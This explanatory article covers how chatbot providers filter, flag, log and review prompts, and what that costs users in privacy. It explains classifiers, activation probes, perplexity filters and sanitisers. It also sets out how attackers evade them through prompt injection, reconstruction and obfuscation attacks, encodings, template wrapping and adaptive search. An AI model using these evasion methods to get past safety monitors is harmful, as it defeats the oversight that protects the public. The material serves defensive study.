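# Prompt filtering and the logging of suspicious queries in chatbots: what they stop and what they cost in privacy

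## What can happen to a prompt before and after the model reads it?

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude combines a language model with other software. The model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The text a user sends is the prompt. Providers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with a biological weapon, but the models do not always refuse. Providers therefore add separate programs that check prompts and answers. They also keep records, which software and sometimes employees search for signs of misuse.

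Checking prompts and keeping records of them affect privacy differently. A program can score a prompt and discard it a moment later. But to notice that one person has asked for the same forbidden help forty times in a week, worded differently each time, it needs some record of the earlier attempts. The simplest record is the prompts themselves, and storing those means also storing the medical questions, family quarrels and bank details of people who meant no harm.

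### Who the attacker is

A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user tries to get a model to give help it is meant to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text the model reads, such as a web page or email, to make it act against its user or operator. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intentions the attacker opposes, which are the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in an injection. Jailbreakers mostly want content that could harm the public, while injectors mostly want something from a particular victim, such as private data or a change to files.

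OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares these attacks to phishing, with a model as the target instead of a person. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV, knowing that the recruiter's software will have a model score it. This can work without direct access to the recruiter's system because a language model predicts the next piece of text from everything in its input, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

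This difference determines what a log can prove. A log ties text to an account. After a jailbreak attempt, that account is the attacker's own, unless someone stole it or opened it under false details. After an injection, it usually belongs to the victim, so banning it would punish the wrong person. The log may preserve the planted text and the address of the page that carried it, which helps the provider protect other people, but it rarely contains the author's name (the CV is an exception). The term "injection" is not always used this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with its current flagship model, uses "direct" prompt injection to mean a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions, in which case the attacker is the account holder.

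Many chatbots are built by businesses that rent a model from a provider. The provider sees the business's account, not the person typing. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product. In *API safeguards tools*, Anthropic describes a similar option and asks customers to cryptographically scramble the identifiers before sending them.

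Even when a log entry is traced to the right person, an attempted jailbreak is weak evidence of bad intent. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. A quarter had tried to jailbreak one, often out of curiosity, for fun or to find something out. The survey counted any attempt to get an answer the chatbot had first refused, so that quarter will include people who merely rephrased a reasonable question.

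### Two prompts on their way through

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a polite letter about a broken boiler and gives her name, address and phone number. Another user asks for help making a toxin, in wording meant to disguise the request. No provider publishes every detail of its system, and the order of the steps varies, but OpenAI and Anthropic have described enough for us to follow both prompts through most of the process.

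Some checks apply to the account rather than the wording of the prompt. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists defences against fraudulent sign-ups and a comparison of sudden spikes in activity with an account's typical use. Hourly request limits also slow down anyone trying thousands of variants of a prompt. The tenant and the toxin-seeker both pass these checks because each sends only one message from an ordinary account.

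Software then examines the text. An input filter is a program separate from the chatbot's model that scores a prompt and lets it pass, blocks it or sends it on for closer checking. A sanitiser changes the prompt or an attached document before the model reads it, for example by removing suspected instructions. A flag is a filter's mark that a prompt or exchange looks like misuse, and it may or may not lead to a refusal. OpenAI runs a fast classifier over all conversations with Astra to detect messages about biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. It would pick out the toxin request but not the boiler letter. It would also pick out a student's homework on toxins, so a slower model then classifies the response by type of threat and blocks it only if it counts as high-risk. Anthropic also has a milder option than blocking. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware,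 the company can add instructions to the text the model receives, to steer the answer.

If the prompt reaches the model, the model may still refuse it, because it has been trained to refuse some requests. For biology, OpenAI does this training separately from the training of its classifiers, so that the model and the classifiers are less likely to share weaknesses. It has also trained Astra with a stricter setting, in which the model refuses a wider range of requests. OpenAI turns this setting on for accounts it assesses as higher risk, so an account's past activity can affect the answers it gets.

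Checks continue while the model writes. An exchange classifier is a filter that judges the model's answer together with the prompt that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Anthropic that first scores the prompt alone, then scores the growing answer in small batches. The filter needs both because an answer in disguised terms can look innocent without the prompt that set up the disguise. For its higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the text on the user's screen pauses while a separate check runs, and it resumes if that check finds nothing harmful. The tenant gets her letter, and the other user gets a refusal if the safeguards work.

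The provider then normally stores both exchanges with the account, the time and any flags. Some business customers can get zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts and answers after responding, subject to stated exceptions. David C advises anyone running a system built on a language model to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs and outputs. He reasons that attackers probably have to refine an attack, and that their failed attempts leave traces.

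Pattern monitoring searches these records, by account or across accounts, for misuse that no single exchange shows. For example, the person seeking the toxin may come back the next day with a series of small questions, each acceptable on its own. OpenAI plans for this in its account of cybersecurity risks, which notes that users can combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole. To watch for harmful cyber use, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account.

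The provider's staff or contractors review some flagged exchanges. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes reviewers who look at the flagged text, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass the case to more specialised colleagues. The company explains that automated systems may detect a signal without capturing the user's intent.

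Consequences for the user range from a warning to a police report. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, ChatGPT typically responds with a warning or a blocked answer, and a ban follows only in very limited circumstances. Anthropic reports banning 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals in the same months, or about 3% of the appeals. The bans cover more than jailbreaking, since Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists sign-up from an unsupported country among the grounds. OpenAI refers a few cases to outside bodies. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, and its *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes reporting apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases.

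### What the percentages measure

A hypothetical filter receives 100,000 prompts in one day, of which 100 are attempts at misuse, and blocks every prompt it flags. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that it flags, is 0.1%, so it flags about 100 harmless prompts. It also flags 98 of the 100 attempts at misuse. Even with this low false positive rate, about half of the day's flags fall on innocent users. If misuse were ten times rarer, about nine flags in ten would be mistaken.

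Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under a stated test. Suppose the developer had tried the filter on a fixed attack set, a list of attacks written before the test and not changed in response to the defence. Two attacks out of 100 got forbidden help, a success rate of 2%. Now take one attacker with one forbidden question and 50 attempts. If every attempt had the same 2% chance, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works would be

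1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If a filter misses 2% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries fifty times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and fifty near-copies of a failed prompt may all fail. But an attacker can succeed more often than this calculation predicts by using the defence's responses to revise each new attempt. This is called an adaptive attack, and it is why Nasr and colleagues object to the common practice of testing defences on old lists of attacks. OpenAI's multi-turn tests of Astra account for repeated attempts. Given a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

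The effort those attempts take also depends on whether the attacker can reuse one that succeeds. A universal jailbreak is a single attack strategy that works on most or all forbidden questions in a field, so someone who finds one does not have to start again for each question.

### Two phrases that mislead

In security, "prompt sanitisation" means removing attacks to protect the system, such as an instruction hidden in a CV. In privacy research, the same term means removing personal details to protect the user. *Prεεmpt* (2025) uses "prompt sanitizer" in the privacy sense, for a program that transforms the sensitive parts of a prompt. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) describes three ways to do this: replacing a name or phone number with a labelled placeholder, replacing a full address with a vague description, or substituting a code whose key stays in a local table under access control. Applied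 to the boiler letter, any of these would alter the tenant's name or address but leave a planted instruction untouched, whereas a security sanitiser would remove the instruction and leave the personal details.

Removing personal details also has limits. In the tests in *BodhiPromptShield*, replacing them with vague descriptions did not control the exposure of identifying details. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) reviews attacks that reconstruct or infer sensitive facts from the remaining context. Half of the regular users in Grosse and Ebert's survey reported sanitising their data, meaning that they did this kind of editing themselves.

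"Second stage" is also ambiguous. Some writers mean a filter that backs up the model's own refusals, which count as the first stage. Others mean the later check within a two-stage filter, where a first check that uses little compute screens all traffic and a second check that uses more examines whatever the first flags. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about a tenth of all traffic went on to the second check. That figure is not a refusal rate, because a flag at the first check only sends the exchange to the second. Test results can be misread too. OpenAI's main jailbreak tests of Astra measure the model without its production filters, so they do not show how often an attack would get through the finished product.

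### Four reasons for keeping a prompt

Providers store prompts for at least four purposes, and one copy of a conversation can serve several of them. They keep chat history so that users can return to old conversations, and they train on conversations to improve later models. They also store prompts for security, which includes pattern monitoring, human review and abuse investigations. A law or a court may also require them to keep the text.

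A setting that stops a provider from using chats for one purpose often still allows other uses. Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* compares the policies of four providers. OpenAI does not train on ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, but it may review them for abuse. Anthropic may use conversations flagged by its safety systems even if the user has opted out of training, and Microsoft does not let Copilot users opt out of human review entirely. OpenAI can also keep a deleted chat beyond its normal retention period for legal or security reasons. Most of Grosse and Ebert's respondents did not know that providers could train models on their data or that they could opt out.

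The risks depend on why the provider stores the prompt. Anyone who gets into the account can read the chat history. Training may leave traces of a prompt in a later model, and somebody might extract them. Security storage exposes the text to reviewers and, in rare cases, to the police. How much misuse detection adds to these risks depends on what the provider would have kept anyway. If the tenant leaves her boiler letter in her chat history for years, detection adds a possible reader and perhaps a copy that remains after she deletes the chat. If she writes it in a temporary chat, security storage may be the main reason a copy still exists the next day.

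## How do input filters and sanitisers work?

Filters differ mainly in how much they read. The simplest check a prompt against a list of words. Others estimate how probable its wording is, assess what the user is requesting, read the model's answer alongside the prompt, or use the numbers the model computes as it writes. All of them work within one conversation. A filter can read the earlier turns, which the chatbot normally passes to the model again with every new message. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends checking them because a user can spread a harmful request over several turns.

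### Lists of words and known attacks

A word or pattern rule flags any prompt that contains a listed term or fits a listed form. It needs almost no computing, and anyone can see why it flagged a prompt. But a list containing the name of a toxin will flag a student's homework question and miss a harmful request that uses a synonym, another language or an encoding. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no such list can be complete, because the words that signal harm form an open-ended set and depend on context.

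*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser kind of list. It stores known jailbreak prompts, finds the three most similar to a new prompt, and flags the new one if the match is close. It compares the remaining prompts with summaries of attack strategies, which it compiles from research papers. The system then checks the model's answer. If it finds an attack that the prompt checks missed, it stores the prompt so that it can recognise similar ones later. To learn this way, the filter's operator has to keep the prompts that the filter missed.

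### Improbable text

In 2023 researchers showed that an automated search could find strings of near-gibberish which, when added to a forbidden request, led a model to comply. Such strings stand out statistically. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and perplexity measures how badly a text fits those predictions. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N,

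log perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

A perplexity filter flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen limit. The perplexity is 20 if the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, and 5,000 if it gives every token a probability of 1 in 5,000, as it might for gibberish.

Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short burst of gibberish. If a prompt has 90 ordinary tokens, each with a predicted probability of 1 in 20, followed by 10 strange ones at 1 in 5,000, its overall perplexity is only about 35. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring each short stretch separately, and here it would find a ten-token stretch with a perplexity of 5,000.

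Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both versions on five small open models. They set the limit at the highest perplexity in a standard list of plainly worded harmful requests, so every request on that list passed by design. Perplexity measures how unusual the wording is, not how harmful the request is. The filter caught nearly all the machine-made strings, but it also flagged about 6% of ordinary prompts, or 9% in the windowed version. Grammatical mistakes raise perplexity, and serial numbers might too. Jain and colleagues concluded that blocking prompts on perplexity alone would be too heavy-handed, but that a high score could be used to route a prompt to other defences.

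An attacker who knows about the test can also search for strings that look probable. The search tools of 2023 mostly failed at this, but *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports adapted strings with perplexity well below that of natural prompts.

### Classifiers and judges

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following a written rule. PromptGuard, a small language model from Meta, reads text and outputs a probability that it is an attack. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a version with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about a hundredth the size of the smaller chat model in their tests. They flagged everything that scored above 0.5. The exact cutoff probably mattered little, since most of PromptGuard's scores fall below 0.2 or above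 0.8.

PromptGuard seems to detect attacks largely by their form. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, it stopped almost all injections introduced by a stock phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, but made almost no difference when the phrase was missing. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern with jailbreaks. PromptGuard caught every prompt built on two widely shared templates but none of the encoded ones.

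Llama Guard, also from Meta, is a language model that labels text "safe" or "unsafe". It has the advantage of checking both prompts and answers. In Chang and colleagues' tests, its strengths were nearly the reverse of PromptGuard's. Llama Guard 4 caught every prompt written in the encoding, but only about half of the prompts built on one template and two-thirds of those built on the other.

A written verdict discards information, because a judge that was barely persuaded writes the same word as one that was certain. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the verdict on a borderline prompt can change from one run to the next. In SelfGrader, Zhang and colleagues instead ask the judge to grade a prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 9, and read the probability it assigns to each digit before it writes anything. If it gives 70% to the digit 8 and 30% to the digit 6, the harm grade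 is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4. A separate question asks how harmless the prompt is. If that grade is 1.4, the final score is

0.5 × 7.4 + 0.5 × (9 − 1.4) = 7.5,

and the filter blocks the prompt if 7.5 exceeds its threshold. Asking both ways should partly cancel a judge's general tendency to grade high or low.

DataSentinel detects prompt injection by using a decoy, a model trained to be easily diverted by instructions in the text it reads. The decoy receives the suspect text along with an instruction to repeat a short code. If it doesn't repeat the code, something in the text probably diverted it. DataSentinel catches some injections that PromptGuard misses, but harmless text can also trigger it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) failed most of its ordinary tasks when DataSentinel screened its data.

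### Reading the answer with the prompt

A filter that reads only the prompt has to predict what the model will write. Anthropic's first system of this kind therefore paired an input filter with an output filter that read only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the output filter scores the answer after every token, estimating whether the whole answer will turn out harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the filter flags the answer, and the surrounding software has to stop it at once. During testing, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag, and one tester's report looked at first like a universal jailbreak.

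Cunningham and colleagues later identified two kinds of attack that got past this pair of filters. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters the pieces of a forbidden request through a long, harmless text and has the model put them together. No single piece looks harmful to the input filter. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to answer in disguised terms. The input filter checks only the prompt that explains the disguise, and the output filter checks only the disguised answer. Sharma and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and trained their input filter to block prompts that set up a code.

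An exchange classifier has the key and the message together. It also has a second chance to catch a reconstruction attack, because the model often reassembles the pieces in its answer, in a form like the codes the filter has learned to block. Cunningham and colleagues built one by giving an existing input classifier, with no special training, the growing answer as well as the prompt. Paid testers then found serious failures at about half the earlier rate, though the filter needed about 50% more computing. Most of the later changes to the system were attempts to reduce this extra computing.

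### Training on a written list of rules

To train a filter, a developer needs many examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, but real attempts to get help with biological or chemical weapons are rare. Anthropic generates its examples from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the filter should block and the kinds it should allow. In an example from Anthropic's 2025 announcement of the method, the rules allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas.

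Sharma and colleagues describe how to generate a filter's training examples from written rules. A language model without training in refusal writes prompts for each category in the rules, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Software multiplies the remaining examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also give a model descriptions of known attack techniques and have it invent new ones. The filter learns from the whole collection. If a new kind of misuse appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples.

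The allowed categories are as important as the forbidden ones. A filter trained only on weapons and small talk could flag all chemistry as suspicious, so the allowed list includes topics such as common medicines and school chemistry.

A company can train a filter like this without keeping its customers' prompts. Sharma and colleagues, for example, collected additional harmless prompts from contractors rather than from real traffic. But a company needs at least some access to real conversations to find out how often the filter is wrong about them. To measure how many refusals their finished filter added, Sharma and colleagues ran it on 5,000 conversations sampled at random from Anthropic's chatbot.

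### Reading the model's internal activity

A language model processes each token through a series of layers, which compute long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small formula that turns these numbers into a score. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's activations contain, and later adapted them to monitor for misuse, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

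The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = W · ψ + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W holds the weights, and b is a constant. The result z is called a logit, and p is the same score expressed as a probability. A logit of 0 corresponds to 50%, −2 to about 12% and 2 to about 88%. Cunningham and colleagues' probe uses activations from every layer, because versions that used fewer layers missed more attacks.

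Training a probe to work while the model writes raises a difficulty. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared paragraph, since half of the exchanges that start that way turn out harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead give each token t a weight in training that grows with its own logit:

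wₜ = e^(zₜ/τ) / Σ e^(z/τ),

where the sum runs over all the scored tokens of the exchange. With the setting they used, τ = 1, a token with a logit of 2 counts about 150 times as much as one with a logit of −3. The probe can therefore score the opening paragraph as harmless at almost no penalty. If it gives a high score anywhere in an exchange that stays harmless, the penalty is severe, as it should be when a single flag can cut off an answer.

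The researchers also average the logits over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token cannot cause a whole exchange to be flagged. In use, they replace this with a running average, which is simpler to compute.

An attacker can reword a prompt freely but has less control over what happens inside the model. *AI Security Leaderboard* gives this as a reason why monitors that read activations can be harder to bypass than filters that read only text. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) supports this with experiments on several model families, in which jailbreak prompts left strong and consistent signals in the activations. These signals may still weaken in attacks designed to suppress them.

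Probes also have practical limits. Only whoever runs a model can access its activations, so a business that rents a model from a provider usually cannot add its own probe. Each probe fits only one model, so a provider that releases a new model has to train a new probe. Cunningham and colleagues found that theirs flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### Two stages and one score

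Constitutional Classifiers++, the system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, combines these parts. A linear probe monitors every exchange while the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate exchange classifier, which Anthropic made by further training one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two logits:

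z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Anthropic does not publish its thresholds, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the system escalates an exchange when the probe's running average rises above −2, and blocks it when the final score rises above 0. Each new token contributes a tenth of the running average.

A student asks how a plant toxin stops cells from making protein. The model begins a textbook answer, and the running average stands at −3. Then the name of the toxin appears, with a logit of 4:

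0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 4 = −2.3.

That is still below the limit, so one alarming word has no effect. The next token has a logit of 3, and the average becomes 0.9 × (−2.3) + 0.1 × 3 = −1.77. The system now escalates the exchange. The classifier reads the question and the answer so far, finds ordinary biology, and returns −4:

z_final = 0.55 × (−1.77) + 0.45 × (−4) ≈ −2.77.

This is a probability of about 6%. The student gets the rest of the answer and never learns about the second check.

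Suppose someone uses disguised wording to ask for help making the toxin, and the probe gives the same score of −1.77. The classifier, which processes the answer together with the prompt that set up the disguise, returns 5. The final score is about 1.28, or 78%, and the system blocks the exchange. Averaging the two probabilities instead of the logits would have given only about 53%, so using logits gives more influence to a classifier whose probability is close to 0 or 1.

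The system uses both scores because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on a collection of past jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. A probe combined with a small classifier also missed fewer attacks than a pair of classifiers that used more compute.

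The probe can flag many exchanges because a flag sends them to the classifier instead of refusing them. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic for a month without letting it act on the results. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 5,500 and the whole system would have refused 50. If every flag had meant a refusal, thousands of people would have lost an answer. With escalation, a mistaken flag uses some computing and may cause a short delay.

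The probe has to escalate exchanges readily because the classifier cannot catch harmful ones that the probe lets through. If the probe escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the final score blocks 95% of those, the system stops 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. Raising the threshold for escalation would reduce computation but lower the 98% figure, and even a better classifier could not recover the additional exchanges missed.

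The first of OpenAI's two checks looks for a subject rather than an attack. In the 2025 system card for GPT-5, that subject was biology, and for Astra it also includes chemistry and cybersecurity. By design, a student's homework on toxins reaches the slower check, whereas Anthropic's probe may let it pass at once. A topic check should be harder to evade with a new style of jailbreak, as long as the subject remains recognisable, but it also flags many more innocent people. A stored flag would reveal what someone had asked about but almost nothing about why.

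### Setting the threshold

Any filter that gives a score needs a threshold, which its developer can set to make the filter lenient or strict. One early Anthropic prototype, with thresholds set to catch as much as possible, would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

For a later version, Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives for three sets of harmless prompts. They then tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output filters, and chose the one that caught the most attacks within those limits. On longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, the filters could add at most half a percentage point to the false positive rate. On single questions from WildChat, the limit was 5%. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the filters could add up to five percentage points.

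*Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a defence that instead uses the threshold with the highest F1 score, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. The share of correct flags falls as attacks become rarer, as in the earlier example of 100,000 prompts, so a threshold chosen on test data full of attacks may work badly for a public chatbot. A limit on the false positive rate avoids this problem.

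A filter's refusal rate depends on whose prompts the developer tests. Cunningham and colleagues set their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and in its first week it refused 0.038% of Anthropic's real traffic. Anthropic's users evidently wrote a smaller share of prompts that trigger the filter. On a service for chemists, the refusal rate might be higher than in testing.

The two stages of a cascade also need thresholds chosen for different purposes. In an earlier two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from their past tests, and accepted that this would send more traffic to the second stage. They set the second threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat when that stage was run alone.

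### Rewriting a prompt instead of blocking it

A sanitiser avoids some unnecessary refusals, but its errors can be harder to notice because the user still gets an answer and may not know that the sanitiser changed the question.

One early method was to have another model paraphrase every prompt. Near-gibberish attack strings work only if they reach the chatbot almost unchanged, and a paraphrase usually drops them. Jain and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT as the paraphraser. On one model, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests without an attack string. On another, it fell only from 96% to 88%, because that model complied with most plain harmful requests anyway. Paraphrasing removed the attack string but kept the request, so the result still depended on whether the model refused it.

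Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless prompts, by about 10% on two models and 15% on a third. Sometimes ChatGPT answered the prompt instead of rephrasing it, so the next model received an answer in place of the question. Paraphrasing could also make a request to correct a sentence's grammar pointless by correcting it first, or change an exact date or a quotation from the lease that the tenant's letter to her landlord may depend on.

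A milder method leaves the words alone and changes how the software divides them into tokens. A model might receive "study" and "ing" instead of "studying". This disrupted attack strings on two of the three models Jain and colleagues tested, but it still lowered the quality of answers. It also raised one model's rate of compliance with harmful requests that contained no attack string from about 6% to 11%, perhaps because the model had learned to refuse from normally divided text.

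*Against The Achilles' Heel* also describes SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in a prompt by inserting some, swapping others or replacing a stretch. It adapts randomised smoothing, which runs a system on several altered copies of an input and takes the majority result. If each copy independently has a 70% chance of breaking an attack, the chance that most of five copies break it is about 84%. Running the copies takes extra computing, and the changes that break an attack string can also alter a telephone number, a drug dose or a line of code.

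The survey describes a related method, erase-and-check, that uses altered copies only to decide whether to block. It deletes tokens one at a time, up to a set limit, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. The prompt passes only if every version does. If an attacker has added a string to the end of a harmful request, one version should contain the request alone. But each extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per check and 21 independent checks, about 2% of harmless prompts would fail.

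### Removing instructions from outside text

These rewriting methods treat the whole prompt as suspect. Defences against prompt injection can be narrower, because the user's instruction is trustworthy and only the text from outside needs cleaning. DataFilter, which Wang and colleagues built from an open model with 8 billion parameters, takes both the instruction and the outside text as input. For example, it might receive a recruiter's request to assess a candidate, followed by the candidate's CV. It copies out the CV without any instructions planted in it, and the recruiter's model processes the copy. This design does not protect against jailbreaks, where the user's own instruction is the attack.

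DataFilter needs the recruiter's request because many instructions in ordinary documents are harmless, such as the items in an emailed to-do list. In an early experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a filter that read only the outside text. It blocked every attack in one set of tests by deleting nearly everything phrased as a command, including harmless instructions. A filter that also reads the request has some basis for deciding which commands belong in the document.

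To train it, the researchers took about 19,000 ordinary examples, each consisting of an instruction and some accompanying text. They kept one clean copy of each and made three more with a different kind of simulated injection, using an instruction borrowed from another example. The filter learned to reproduce the original text each time:

loss = −log p(clean text | instruction, received text).

The filter learns from the clean copies to leave harmless text alone. The researchers put 20% of the injections at the start of the text, 20% at the end and the rest at random points in between, so that the filter would not learn to look in only one place.

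Early versions of the filter also sometimes invented a continuation after deleting an injection, instead of copying the rest of the document, because language models learn to complete unfinished text. Wang and colleagues then cut some of the training texts short, so that the correct output also ended abruptly. They added a special marker for the end of the cleaned text to stop the filter from repeating itself endlessly.

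Sanitisers can also damage text meant for software. Many tools return their results in JSON, a format that labels each piece of data and depends on exact brackets and quotation marks. If a sanitiser deletes part of a JSON file as though it were prose, the next program may not be able to read it. Wang and colleagues therefore split the file into its labels and values, clean each one separately and then reassemble it.

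DataFilter works poorly when the user's instruction is very long, so developers have to extract the short request from any background material and pass only that to the filter. The filter also adds computation whenever new outside text arrives. Because it is itself a language model, an attacker can address instructions to it as well as to the model it protects. DataFilter resisted attacks of this kind that the researchers wrote by hand, but most attacks succeeded when an automated search adapted them to the filter.

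## How well do filters do on known attacks and ordinary users?

A filter can err by missing an attack or by flagging a harmless prompt. Developers usually measure missed attacks on fixed attack sets, and mistaken flags on public collections of harmless prompts or on real traffic. Neither figure means much without the other. For example, Zhang and colleagues compared their own filter, SelfGrader, with others including QGuard, which blocked every attack in six test sets but also nearly every harmless prompt.

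### Anthropic's tests in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers, an input filter and a separate output filter, on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The set included many of the most effective attacks on models of the time, and others designed to get past classifiers. According to Anthropic's 2025 announcement, 86% of the attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers running. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that Claude would otherwise have answered.

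The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals on real conversations by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals amounted to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations Anthropic tested and was not statistically significant.

The 2026 system, Constitutional Classifiers++, had a much larger test, a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues found that it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the 0.38% is an increase in Claude's refusals, estimated from a small sample, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the filter would have refused. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older system on real traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries. By that comparison, refusals fell by about a third.

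| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Added computing (older system = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The researchers measured these refusal rates at different times, so small differences between them may reflect changes in traffic. The final system's clearest advantage over the two before it is that it needs less computing. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

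Some of that saving came from ordinary engineering. An updated exchange classifier, running alone, needed a third of the computing of the first one. Screening traffic with a smaller classifier brought the total reduction to a factor of 5.4, and replacing that smaller classifier with a probe cut the remaining computing about eightfold. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe attached to an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running a separate model with 4 billion parameters as a filter would need about 8 billion.

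They also tested their filters on about 7,000 exchanges from people's past attempts to break Anthropic's safeguards. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe and obtained harmful answers. A probe combined with a classifier did better. The researchers chose each part's weight using the same attacks they scored the combination on, which could inflate its score, but equal weights did almost as well.

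### Changing the format of a request

A filter that scores well on a fixed set of attacks may miss the same requests in another format. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested the filter Llama Guard on 100 plainly worded harmful requests and three altered versions of each. Llama Guard caught 72% of the originals, 50% of the requests wrapped in a template, 20% of those placed inside computer code, and 12% of those that were encoded.

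Each version kept the harmful purpose of the original, so the change of format probably explains most of the fall in detection. The percentages are rough because there were only 100 prompts of each kind. The true detection rate for encoded prompts, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 20%. A prompt that the filter misses may not succeed as an attack, because the chatbot might refuse the request or fail to decode it.

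The results may not apply to other versions of Llama Guard either. In the tests by Chang and colleagues described earlier, Llama Guard 4 caught every encoded prompt. The newer version may be better at catching them, or the two groups may have used different encodings.

Yang and colleagues' own filter looks for prompts that differ from its training examples and then trains on them. It identified 95.5% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks in their test and typically needed two rounds of training to reach its best performance against a new type of jailbreak. As with GuardrailAgent, the operator has to keep those prompts for the filter to learn from them.

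Another way to test a filter on unfamiliar material is to write new attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten openly available filters on 1,445 prompts, most of them from published collections. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the best overall score, classifying 85.3% correctly. Over 60% of the prompts were harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored more than 60%. Qwen3Guard correctly classified 91.0% of the published prompts, but only 33.8% of the 145 new ones that Young wrote.

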